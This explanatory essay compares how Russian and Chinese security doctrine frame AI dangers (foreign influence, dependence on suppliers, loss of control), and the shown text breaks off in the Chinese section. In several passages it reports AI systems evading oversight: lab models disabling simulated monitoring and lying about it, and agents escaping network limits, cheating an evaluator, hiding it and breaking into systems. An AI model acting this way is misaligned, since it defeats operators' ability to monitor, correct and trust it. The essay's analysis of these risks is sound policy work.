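# How Russian and Chinese Security Doctrine Describes the Dangers of AI, and the Prospects for Shared Safety Norms

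## What is the difference between an information threat, a sovereignty threat and a loss of control?

Russian and Chinese security doctrine consists of the decrees, strategies, Party decisions and official statements in which the two governments set out what threatens the state and how it should respond. Artificial intelligence (AI) has taken up a growing share of these texts since the late 2010s. They mostly describe it as a danger that comes through people and other states, such as a foreign government that uses AI to sway the public or a foreign company whose technology the country has come to depend on. Much of the research literature on AI safety focuses instead on the risk that AI systems could escape the control of the people who run them. The great-power summits of autumn 2026 have made it a practical question whether governments with such different fears could agree on common safety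 rules.

### Three kinds of danger

An information threat works through what people read, hear and come to believe. The typical case is a foreign chatbot that spreads hostile values among the millions who use it for homework or news. Russian and Chinese officials have Western chatbots in mind, but other governments could see Chinese chatbots the same way. For China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named none and said the Chinese government works hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's named a few and added government-sponsored ones. The models were answering as Chinese regulators require, not malfunctioning, and a government elsewhere might well object to those answers.

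A sovereignty threat comes from dependence. For example, a country's banks and ministries might run on a model hosted by a foreign supplier, whose government could order the supplier to switch it off. A shutdown would do harm even if the model's answers had been faultless, and the mere possibility of one gives that government leverage. Russia has some experience of being cut off. President Vladimir Putin updated the national AI strategy in February 2024, and the new text attributes new challenges partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", according to the state news agency TASS.

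In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and resists correction. This can happen without a foreign adversary. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) might be told to stay off the internet but find a way onto it, hide this from the monitoring software and carry on when someone tries to stop it.

The three dangers have different remedies as well as different causes. A government can counter an information threat by blocking a chatbot or requiring changes to its answers, and it can address a sovereignty threat by funding a domestic model to reduce its dependence on foreign ones. Neither measure does much about loss of control, because operators can lose control of a domestic model as easily as a foreign one. Technical research on how models acquire goals would help, as would limits on what AI agents are allowed to access.

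### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The usual reference for "loss of control" is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down. They would also need a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity, for instance with access to cloud computing or permission to run code.

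The evidence on capabilities in February 2026 came largely from laboratories. Researchers who told models to reach a goal "at all costs" saw them disable simulated oversight mechanisms and then make false statements about having done so. A system's propensity to use such capabilities depends mainly on misalignment, meaning that it has goals its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment can arise without malice on anyone's part. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

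Bengio and colleagues give no figure for the likelihood of a loss of control and write that expert opinion "varies greatly". Some experts think the necessary capabilities will never arrive, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems in early 2026 posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents still failed at longer tasks.

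Events in the summer of 2026 made part of that assessment out of date. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that should have been isolated from each other. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide this, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and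 an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system. The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

The panel also used a wider definition, under which control is lost once people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), similarly describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Neither definition requires the loss to be permanent. The OpenAI incident does not meet the February definition, because people did stop it, but it comes much closer to meeting the panel's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) widens the term in another way by including scenarios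 where people passively cede control to machines, which Bengio and colleagues leave to a separate chapter on human autonomy. Two governments could therefore sign a text against "loss of control" and mean quite different events by it.

Experts also disagree about what the incidents mean. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called them a "real-world preview" of losing control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see a crisis in the effort to align AI systems with human intentions. Both had contributed to the February report, so the disagreement is among people who know the same evidence. The warnings from the two expert bodies and the article are not three independent opinions, because Bengio chairs one body, co-chairs the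 other and wrote the article.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually separate safety, which concerns accidents and malfunctions, from security, which concerns enemies. Russian *bezopasnost* and Chinese *anquan* each cover both. According to the conference paper *Lost in Translation* (2020), four of the six official UN languages use a single word for both. For AI, the distinction also separates loss of control from information and sovereignty threats, so a translator who chooses one English word is often also interpreting which kind of danger the text means.

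Senior Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, concluded from the context that they meant national security and the state's sovereign control over the technology, though to an AI safety researcher the phrase sounds like a promise to keep machines under human control. Official names have the same ambiguity. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework as a technical document of the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. "Safety" in the first name and "security" in the second are both translations of the Chinese word *anquan*.

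The Russian case is the national AI strategy of 2019, which made *bezopasnost* one of its principles for developing AI. In CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019), a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, the principle appears as "security", close to "technological sovereignty". The Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2024), in its own English account of the strategy's principles, lists "Safety of AI systems" and "Security of AI systems" separately. Putin had amended the strategy in between, so some of the difference may come from the Russian text. Even so, someone who read only the CSET summary would think of attackers and foreign suppliers, while someone who read only Kaspersky's account would see what looks like a commitment to making AI systems behave safely.

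The word *anquan* does not by itself show which meaning is intended, but context often can. In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan noticed that the clause appears among measures on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while the drafters deal with AI-generated content elsewhere. He inferred that they meant large-scale threats to public safety. Colville warns against generalising from such cases. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that some Western analysts took as a sign of convergence. Ten of the 17 also contributed to a national standard that requires developers to test their models for 31 risks, a list headed by violations of "core socialist values". Each reading is sound for the documents it concerns.

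Diplomats can work around the problem with effort. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, negotiated a shared glossary of nuclear terms by consensus. The 2022 edition (P5, 2022) has a chapter titled "Nuclear Safety and Security".

### What each kind of source can prove

Official texts differ greatly in weight. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest as evidence of state policy.

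| Kind of source | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Decrees and laws | What state bodies and companies have to do | That they do it |
| White papers | The position a government has agreed on and wants others to read | Which danger comes first when two of them conflict |
| Technical standards | What developers must test for, or soon will | What the top leadership fears most |
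| Leaders' speeches | What has the leader's attention, and which words officials will repeat | A settled plan, or the means to carry it out |
| Scholars' articles | Which arguments circulate near the government | State policy |

Russian doctrine usually comes in the strongest form. Putin approved both the Kremlin's *Strategy of national security of the Russian Federation* (2021) and the AI strategy by decree. But a decree does not bind everyone equally. The 2024 amendments instruct federal agencies to follow the AI strategy in their planning but only recommend it to regional and local governments, according to BABL AI's *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*. In China, decisions by the Party's leading bodies also belong in the top row because ministries take their direction from them, although they are not laws. These decisions can be very brief. The 2024 call for AI oversight was a single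 clause, and Sheehan could not tell from it which risks the leaders had in mind.

How white papers and technical standards should rank is debatable for China. The AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, but it was issued under the guidance of the country's most powerful internet regulator, and within four months of the first version the standards committee had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. They caution that although the second version covers nearly thirty risks, including loss of control, the aim of controlling politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. A risk's inclusion on the list shows that experts and regulators have considered it, but not that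 they give it high priority. The lists also go out of date quickly, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) already cites a third version.

Speeches are easy to overrate. In 2017 Putin declared that the leading country in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and three years later Russia still lagged far behind. Signatures on international declarations are also easy to overrate. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) in Britain in 2023, but the text imposed no new requirements, and Sheehan points out that Beijing also came because it feared exclusion from international rule-making. A leader's words deserve more weight when they repeat what a ministry has already written. A Chinese ministry committee demanded in its 2021 ethical norms that AI always remain under human control, and President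 Xi Jinping repeated the demand in 2023.

Scholars' articles should be read differently for the two countries. Senior Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies and, in Sheehan's judgement, often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, so their arguments can be an early sign of official thinking. One, from Tongji University, has argued that the state should class existential risk from AI as a matter of national security, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #20*. The proposal suggests that the government had not yet done so. In Russia, Alexander Ignatov works at a presidential academy in Moscow, yet his article with Kerimi, *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, is fairly critical. They describe Russian AI policy as securitised, meaning that officials present an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional state powers, and they expect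 this to leave less room for developers outside the state. Such work is useful as analysis but is weak evidence of what the government intends.

### Where the three countries stand, and who fears what

In late 2026 American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the most capable AI models. The best Chinese models are some months behind, and Russia is not a contender at the frontier. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2020) found Russia well behind both countries. State-owned firms led its AI development, and the government excluded Yandex, the country's largest technology company, from national planning because it distrusted the company. Putin still wants Russia to develop its own AI. In April 2026 he announced a new committee on AI strategy and stressed the need for independence (GMT8 Press, *Putin announced the establishment of a committee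 to develop Russia's artificial intelligence*, 2026). Because Russia is behind, it has more immediate reason to worry about foreign suppliers than about losing control of a model in one of its own laboratories.

A state's fears about AI probably follow its interests to some extent, though a fear that suits somebody's interests may still be well founded. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, comes close to saying that interests fully explain these fears. It argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and the indispensable partners in controlling it, while Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its experience of regulating data.

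Western officials and lawmakers also worry about sovereignty and foreign influence, and some of China's most respected scientists worry about loss of control. The European Commission has had an executive vice-president for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy" since December 2024. That same year, the US Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, out of concern over data and foreign influence on what Americans watch. In China, Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory and has briefed the Party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves beyond human ability, and warned that without countermeasures the outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. The list of countries that nominated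 members of the report's advisory panel includes China but not the United States or Russia.

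## What dangers does Russian security doctrine see in AI?

Russia has no separate doctrine on the dangers of AI. Its officials mostly describe them in terms the government first developed for the internet, above all "information security", which in official Russian usage means protection from harmful content and influence as well as from attacks on networks and data. The governing texts are the Information Security Doctrine of 2016, two decrees of 2021 and the national AI strategy of 2019, which Putin amended in 2024 and which is the only one mainly about AI. In the autumn of 2026 Putin twice spoke at length about AI, and a few of his remarks came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than the security decrees do.

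### Ten years of decrees

Putin approved the Information Security Doctrine in December 2016, replacing one from 2000. It does not mention AI, and most of the threats it lists come from other states. It says that foreign governments are building up the means to attack Russian networks for military purposes, and that foreign intelligence services use psychological influence to destabilise countries from within. It also describes a growing effort to influence Russians, especially the young, and so erode the country's traditional spiritual and moral values. The doctrine treats technological weakness as a danger in itself, since Russian industry relied on foreign electronics and software and its development therefore depended on the interests of foreign governments. Russian doctrine thus contained both the information threat and the sovereignty threat about six years before ChatGPT came out. The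 belief that one can steer an opponent by feeding him information is older still, and Soviet military theorists called it reflexive control.

The AI strategy of October 2019 is mainly a plan for economic development, and it is more concerned with Russia falling behind than with harm from the technology. Its principle of *bezopasnost*, a word that covers both safety and security, has two parts in the Russian text. The first forbids using AI to harm citizens and organisations on purpose. The second calls for preventing and minimising the negative consequences of using AI. An English summary that translates the principle as "security" loses the reference to accidental harm, but this is a small loss because the strategy does not say what such harm might be.

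In April 2021 Putin approved a set of policy fundamentals on international information security, Russia's name for its diplomatic programme to regulate states' conduct in the information sphere. Most of the threats they list are uses of information technology, such as interfering in another state's internal affairs, spreading extremism or attacking critical computer systems. The last is technological dominance, which some states might use to monopolise markets, deny advanced technology to others and make them more dependent. That item does not mention AI, but it describes the position of a country without frontier AI quite well.

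The National Security Strategy followed in July 2021 and gives more attention to culture. It warns that "Westernisation" could cause Russia to lose its cultural sovereignty. It accuses multinational internet companies of seeking a monopoly and censoring what they dislike, and argues that foreign equipment leaves Russian networks more open to interference from abroad. AI appears in the chapter on information security as one of the advanced technologies the government should use to improve its defences.

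The amendments of February 2024 tied AI more closely to security. The new text attributes some of Russia's difficulties to sanctions and lists domestic ones, including shortages of computing power and specialists. The amendments also introduced the idea of "trusted" AI technologies, which meet security standards and whose use should rule out harm to people or damage to the interests of society and the state. A chatbot that embarrasses the government could therefore fail this definition, as could a system that malfunctions and injures someone.

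The AI strategy will soon change again. Putin proposed in November 2026 to update it for the period to 2036, according to the Izvestia report *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное* (Шилова, 2026). The security texts may also have changed since July 2025, when Ignatov and Kerimi still worked from the 2016 doctrine and the 2021 strategy. Russia has issued a new National Security Strategy every six years since 2009, so the next would be due in 2027. But the AI documents are the only ones Putin is reported to have put up for revision in autumn 2026.

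### From the Security Council to Valdai

The first sign in 2026 that AI might be moving up the security leadership's agenda is very small. On 10 July Putin held a video conference with the members of his Security Council on threats and challenges to Russia's information security from the creation and introduction of new information technologies. The participants included the prime minister, the defence minister and the director of the Federal Security Service (FSB). The Kremlin's note on the meeting, Президент России's *Совещание с членами Совета Безопасности* (2026), gives the subject in a single sentence, does not mention AI and includes none of the participants' remarks.

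The note shows that when the heads of Russia's security agencies discuss new technology, they do so under the heading of information security, as they have since at least 2016. Nothing in the note supports a connection to the escapes of OpenAI's agents from their restrictions, which were happening in about the same weeks.

Putin was more forthcoming on 1 October at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting where he speaks to Russian and foreign experts. *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), published in the government newspaper Российская газета, reports his remarks on AI, and its title refers to the danger of "digital totalitarianism". Putin said some experts fear that people who have algorithms tuned to their own interests could use the spread of AI to reduce everyone to a common denominator and strip them of their individuality. He warned that the result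 would be as grim and inhuman a dead end as the totalitarian societies of the past. He also asked how states that increasingly run on digital systems can protect their security and identity without cutting themselves off from progress elsewhere.

All of this fits the older doctrine. But Putin also said that there were already recorded cases in which AI "itself takes a decision", based on its own understanding of what is expedient. He said this applied to both civilian and military uses, and that algorithms would take on more and more responsibility. He gave no example, so he might have meant a drone that picks its own target as designed, or an agent like OpenAI's, which did something its makers had tried to prevent.

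The story he told next suggests that he was thinking mainly of the first kind. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Petrov rightly doubted it. According to Теляшев (2026), in *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК*, Putin argued that an algorithm would have taken the same data as grounds for a retaliatory strike. The machine in this story faithfully follows its instructions on false data, and the danger is that nobody is there with the judgement to overrule it.

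His remedy was therefore to keep a human in charge. Ильина (2026), in *Путин ответил на вопрос, использует ли он ИИ*, reports him as saying that AI can and should be a tool in human hands, "at least as of today", that a person must always make the final decision, and that rules for its use are needed now. He seemed fairly confident that people would stay in control. He cited estimates that AI has about 5 trillion connections, against some 1,000 trillion in the human cortex, and that the brain runs on 20 watts while AI systems need the output of power stations. These figures have little bearing on whether people can control a system, because a model with far fewer connections than a brain can still find a way around a network restriction.

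### The dangers in the November speech

Putin made his fullest statement on the dangers of AI on 26 November at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference organised by Sber, a state-controlled bank and one of Russia's main AI developers. He named several dangers that work in different ways, though the press mostly reported them together.

The danger that made headlines was a remote shutdown. *Путин* (Коммерсантъ, 2026), an article in the business daily Kommersant, quotes a warning that Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad presses a button "and everything stops working". A supplier can cut off access to an online model within minutes, but a company that runs foreign software on its own machines has more time. It first loses updates and technical support, and its systems then become less secure and less compatible each month.

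Putin's second warning was that someone might secretly begin to use software inside Russia for their own purposes. He had in mind a foreign product that seems to work normally while it collects data or waits for a command. Kommersant quotes him as calling this "no less dangerous" than the off-switch. The Chinese version by 张 (2026), *普京：俄罗斯不能再陷入“别人按下按钮就能让一切系统停止运行”的处境*, which cites the Kremlin's website and the news agency TASS, quotes him as calling it "even more dangerous". The two versions therefore rank the dangers differently.

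He then said that a model trained on someone else's values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness. At the same conference in November 2023, he had called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of cancelling Russian culture, according to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023). In November 2025, as quoted in TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*, he argued that models influence people's view of the world and end up shaping the "semantic space of entire countries". He also called having Russian models a matter of "state, technological, and, I would say, value sovereignty", in the translation given by Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia’s AI ambitions*. His complaint in 2023 was mainly about unfair treatment of Russian culture, but by 2026 he was warning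 that models influence masses of people without their noticing. The 2016 doctrine had raised a similar concern about foreign pressure on young people, which he now extended to chatbot users.

Putin also spoke of misuse by criminals and hostile states. He said that incidents involving AI had multiplied around the world, and that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used it. Рутковская (2026), in *Путин*, a report on the state television site Vesti, reports that he added that AI multiplies people's mistakes and malicious acts along with their abilities, which traces the danger to human error or intent.

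Another danger comes from AI systems themselves. Putin said in 2026 that AI models had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy". A few years earlier, he said, they had only answered questions, but now they ran agents that plan their own work, connect to other devices, analyse the information stored there and correct their own mistakes in pursuit of a goal set by a person (РИА Новости, *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин*, 2026). He warned that giving AI access to data, systems and resources could create additional threats. He also called for human control over what agents do, according to РБК's summary of the speech, *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026). Few passages in the older texts are as specific about autonomous systems.

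His proposals dealt mostly with the foreign dangers. He wanted support for Russian foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built), and he asked museums, archives and research institutes to digitise more material so that these models could learn Russian values from it. He also called for partnerships between the state and private investors to build data centres quickly. He was less specific about safety, where he wanted changes to the law and a system for managing the technology's development. Парламентская газета's *Путин поручил защитить россиян от угроз ИИ* (2026) stresses that he warned against excessive prohibitions.

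### What it means to control a model's behaviour

Putin also said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its "sovereign" models. An AI safety researcher could say the same about a laboratory, but in Putin's speech the alternative to Russian control is nearly always foreign control.

A country can depend on a foreign model to different degrees. If its users access the model over the internet, the supplier can see their questions, change the answers overnight or end the service. If the country's companies download the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) and run them on their own servers, nobody abroad can switch the model off or read what users type. But the model still has the values it picked up in training, and it may contain hidden behaviour that someone built in. To avoid both, developers would have to train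 a model from scratch on data they chose themselves. That takes a great deal of computing power, which Russia is short of.

Russian companies have often settled for the middle position. When Yandex presented its fifth-generation YandexGPT models in early 2025, it said it had started training the larger one from the weights of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The bank T-Bank also built its models on Qwen. By the logic of Putin's speech, this should be a problem, since Chinese regulators require Chinese models to reflect the values of the Chinese state. But press accounts of the speech contain no complaint about Chinese models. The simplest explanation is that China is a political partner, the weights of Chinese models are free to download, and Russia has few other ways of keeping up.

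Russian technical work on "trusted" AI also suggests what officials expect from control. A research centre at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, has produced checked versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the American software packages that most developers use to build models. Its engineers look for vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. This is useful against hidden flaws in foreign code, but does not help much if the code is sound and the model has learned a goal that nobody intended.

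The two kinds of control nevertheless need many of the same tools. A regulator has to test a model before release, monitor it afterwards and be able to withdraw it, whether the concern is that it repeats foreign propaganda or that it will deceive its operators. The tests would differ, however. An official who cares about values would be satisfied with a model that gives the approved answer every time, while a safety researcher would still want to know whether it behaves the same way when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

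### The securitisation argument

Ignatov and Kerimi offer the most systematic explanation of why Russian officials see AI in this way. They use the Copenhagen School's theory of security, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In this theory, a leader securitises an issue by declaring that survival is at stake, and succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real.

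They combine this theory with a checklist called the key AI sovereignty enablers, which the legal scholar Luca Belli devised for Brazil. It lists what a country needs to develop and govern AI on its own terms, including data, computing capacity, internet connections, reliable electricity, skilled people and cybersecurity. They use the checklist to show how far Russia is from the independence it wants, and the theory to explain how the government has tried to close the gap. Ignatov and Kerimi find that the state has given its security and law enforcement agencies extensive powers over AI, as it did earlier over the internet, and that it influences the main companies in the market. They trace this to worries about the country's stability and to how heavily politicised Russian digital policy is.

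The argument fits the speeches of 2026 well, although it was published more than a year earlier. "They press a button and everything stops working" is close to a textbook case of a threat to survival. The expectation that the state would consolidate its control also fits what happened to Yandex, a once-distrusted company whose Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024.

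The method has limits, however, because Ignatov and Kerimi worked from official documents, statistics and press reports on one country. With such material they can show that security language and security powers occur together, but they cannot easily show that one produced the other. The FSB had wide powers over Russian networks long before the Kremlin worried about chatbots, so it might have acquired the same powers over AI even if Putin had never mentioned sovereignty. The theory also assumes that the audience could refuse to be convinced, and it is hard to tell whether that is true in Russia.

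Putin's warning against excessive bans also fits poorly with the argument. A government that considered AI itself a threat to survival would presumably want to restrict it, whereas Putin wants more of it, faster. The warning and the argument could be reconciled if Russian officials have securitised *foreign* AI and left domestic developers fairly free as long as they are loyal. That would still narrow the space for independent companies, as Ignatov and Kerimi expect, but more through ownership and access to funds than through prohibitions.

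Some of the rhetoric also has a commercial explanation. The president calls for national models and state-backed data centres at a conference run by Sber, which builds such models. Talk of sovereignty helps Sber get support, and Tsinghua CISS believes talk of existential risk helps Silicon Valley in the same way. These commercial interests do not show that either fear is unfounded.

### The case for the Russian view

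The best argument for the Russian view is that what Putin warns about has already happened. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments imposed sanctions and Western suppliers pulled out. Microsoft and Oracle suspended operations in Russia. Gateway House, an Indian foreign policy think tank, counts more than 550 companies whose technology has since left the country and over 320 more that are holding back investment or scaling down. Putin said in November that "our partners simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position. *Путин* (2026), a report in another business daily, Ведомости, describes the button as something Russia has already been through.

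Putin's talk of pressing a button somewhat exaggerates what most suppliers did. They stopped selling and supporting their products, and Russian customers had time to look for replacements. He also did not say why the suppliers left, remarking only that his listeners understood what it was all connected with. But Russian ministries have to plan for the vulnerability whoever is to blame for it. OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold their services from Russia, so a Russian hospital that came to depend on one of their models through an intermediary would be taking a serious risk.

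Replacement has gone better than many expected but is far from complete. Ignatov and Kerimi cite Russian press reports from 2023 that 57% of companies had switched to domestic software and that foreign firms still held 30% of the cybersecurity market. Gateway House is optimistic that sanctions bring self-reliance, and points to Sber's GigaChat, YandexGPT and a Russian AI market worth $6.3 billion in 2025, which it expects to reach $47.5 billion by 2034. Such forecasts are weak evidence. The models are better evidence, but they show only that Russia can keep a service running if foreign providers withdraw theirs. Russia's distance from the frontier suggests that it cannot yet build systems as capable as the ones it has lost access to.

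The claim about values is also partly sound. Models reflect the material and instructions that went into them, as Colville's questions to Chinese chatbots about Uyghur culture showed, and American models presumably carry American assumptions. Showing that a slanted model also forms the consciousness of millions would take evidence about what happens to users over months or years, and the accounts of Putin's speech contain none. People have long resisted slanted newspapers and television, but a chatbot answers each person privately and many people trust it, so experience with the mass media may not be a reliable guide.

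Critics of the Kremlin agree that AI models can shape beliefs, but say that Russia's own models do this too. *Sovereign Intelligence*, from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, which writes as a party to the conflict, argues that Russian models serve the regime's "ontological security". By this it means that they protect the regime's account of what Russia is by promoting official spiritual and moral values against Western pluralism, and that they rely partly on strict censorship. The centre also cites a law that took effect in March 2026 and lets the digital ministry keep a single register of data centres, which it regards as tightening state control over the hardware. If a model can quietly shape what millions believe, so can a Russian model trained on approved archives, and Putin's warning at Valdai about algorithms tuned to the interests of particular people made no exception for governments.

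### Where loss of control appears

The evidence on Russian civilian views about AI escaping human control is limited to a few clauses in official and semi-official texts, some remarks by Putin and the work of individual authors. That is not enough to say what the government believes. Much of what Russian officials think about the subject would circulate inside agencies that do not publish.

The 2019 AI strategy considers machines of human-like generality, which Russians usually call "strong" AI. It describes creating such a system as a complex scientific problem and acknowledges that solving it could have negative as well as positive consequences, because of the social and technological changes that come with AI. The 2024 amendments define strong AI partly by its ability to adapt to changing conditions without human involvement. Neither document warns that such a system might resist correction,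 and both treat its independence as an ability to be achieved.

The most direct statement of these dangers is in the AI ethics code that leading Russian companies, including Sber and Yandex, signed in October 2021. One clause is headed "control of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that makes itself more capable and uses the gain to improve itself further. It encourages signatories to cooperate in identifying ways strong AI might be created and in preventing the threats it could bring, and it places questions about the use of strong AI under state control. Another clause recommends that people be able to cancel significant decisions by AI systems. Researchers who worry about loss of control have asked for much the same things. However, the code is voluntary, and companies give up little by signing such a document when none of them is close to building such a system. The code is also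 typically Russian in relying on the state to keep control, and it does not discuss how the state would do so technically.

Sber's managers are familiar with the debate. Alexander Vedyakhin, the first deputy chairman of the bank's board, co-wrote a Russian book on strong AI in 2021 whose subtitle refers to approaching superintelligence. Outside the large institutions, the Russian researcher Alexey Turchin has written for years about how AI could cause a global catastrophe, and he and David Denkenberger published a detailed classification of such scenarios in the journal *AI & Society*. His work belongs to the international literature on existential risk, and there is no sign that it has influenced Russian doctrine. The starkest language in November 2026 came from Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. On the day of Putin's speech, an РБК headline reported that Kirill saw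 the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI. That is a religious judgement, but the Kremlin listens to the Church on questions of values, and the Church's themes can enter official speech.

In November 2026, Putin covered two of the three conditions for a loss of control given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He covered capability when he described the new autonomy of agents, and opportunity when he warned about their access to data and systems. The reported passages do not cover the third condition, a tendency to do harm. In them, the harmful intention always belongs to a person or a foreign state, and the agent works towards a goal that "a person has set". His earlier remark at Valdai about AI that makes decisions by its own judgment comes closest to the third condition, but he does not repeat it in the accounts of the November speech.

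A policy of keeping a Russian in charge of a Russian model is sufficient if agents are dangerous only because of what people do with them. But the person in charge may not know that anything is wrong if an agent can acquire aims its developers did not intend.

Russia's position in the AI industry probably explains part of the omission. Frontier AI companies see their own models misbehave in tests and have to explain it, while officials in Moscow mostly read about such cases in foreign reports. The subject is also uncomfortable for a government that presents domestic models as the solution to the risks of foreign ones.

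Putin has nevertheless described how his position might change. In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he said that AI research could not be stopped, just as the use of gunpowder could not be. But he added that the nuclear powers had begun to reach agreements with each other once they felt that their weapons threatened human existence. He said the time for an international agreement to regulate AI would come when people understood that its uncontrolled development was a threat. The press accounts of his November 2026 speech do not report him saying that this time has come.

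## What dangers does Chinese security doctrine see in AI?

Chinese security doctrine, unlike Russia's, includes AI as a set field, one of 20 in the "holistic national security concept". President Xi Jinping announced the concept in 2014, and its first priority is the Communist Party's hold on power. Foreign governments and foreign technology feature in it as heavily as they do in Russian doctrine, but China has gone much further in turning its doctrine into detailed rules for the companies that build AI models.

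### Twenty fields and one priority

Xi presented the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central Commission for National Security, a Party body that he chairs. The Chinese term is also translated as the "overall", "comprehensive" or "total" security concept. The fear behind the concept predates Xi's rule. Officials under his two predecessors regularly warned that dissent, protest, online media and corruption threatened the Party, and according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm*, Xi's approach differs from theirs "more in scale than concept".

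The fullest official account of Chinese security doctrine is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), published in May 2025. Goto (2025), in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security*, notes that China had not released a document of this kind before. In the white paper, the people's safety is the purpose of national security, political security is its root, and economic security is its basis. Military, technological, cultural and public security protect these, and international security supports them.

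Xi's 2014 list of security fields had 11 entries and did not include AI. The white paper lists 20, with AI nineteenth, between biology and data. The government expects to keep adjusting the list as the country develops. AI's low position is weak evidence of low priority, since newer fields tend to come at the end.

Chinese security doctrine gives political security real priority. The government defines it as the security of state power and the political system, and above all of the Party's leadership. It argues that without political security China would break up, that a divided China could not achieve "national rejuvenation", and that nobody could then protect the people's long-term interests. It also describes the Party, the people and the country as inseparable, so on this view a threat to the Party is by definition a threat to everyone. The argument is weak here because the interests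 of the Party and the public can diverge. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a corrupt official may do the public a service while embarrassing the Party.

The white paper also tells officials to stop non-political risks from becoming political ones, and the Chinese text refers to "cross-infection" between fields. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, likewise finds that Chinese leaders stress prevention and the links between internal and external threats. For example, software that puts many people out of work is at first an economic problem, but it becomes a political one if those people protest. Concern for political security therefore gives officials a reason to worry about almost any AI accident big enough to anger the public, and does not necessarily displace other concerns about AI.

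### How AI entered the doctrine

The Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen top leaders, held its first study session on AI in October 2018. In November 2021 it reviewed a national security strategy for 2021–2025 and named AI among the fields where the state had to govern security better. The Central Committee issued a short call for AI oversight in July 2024.

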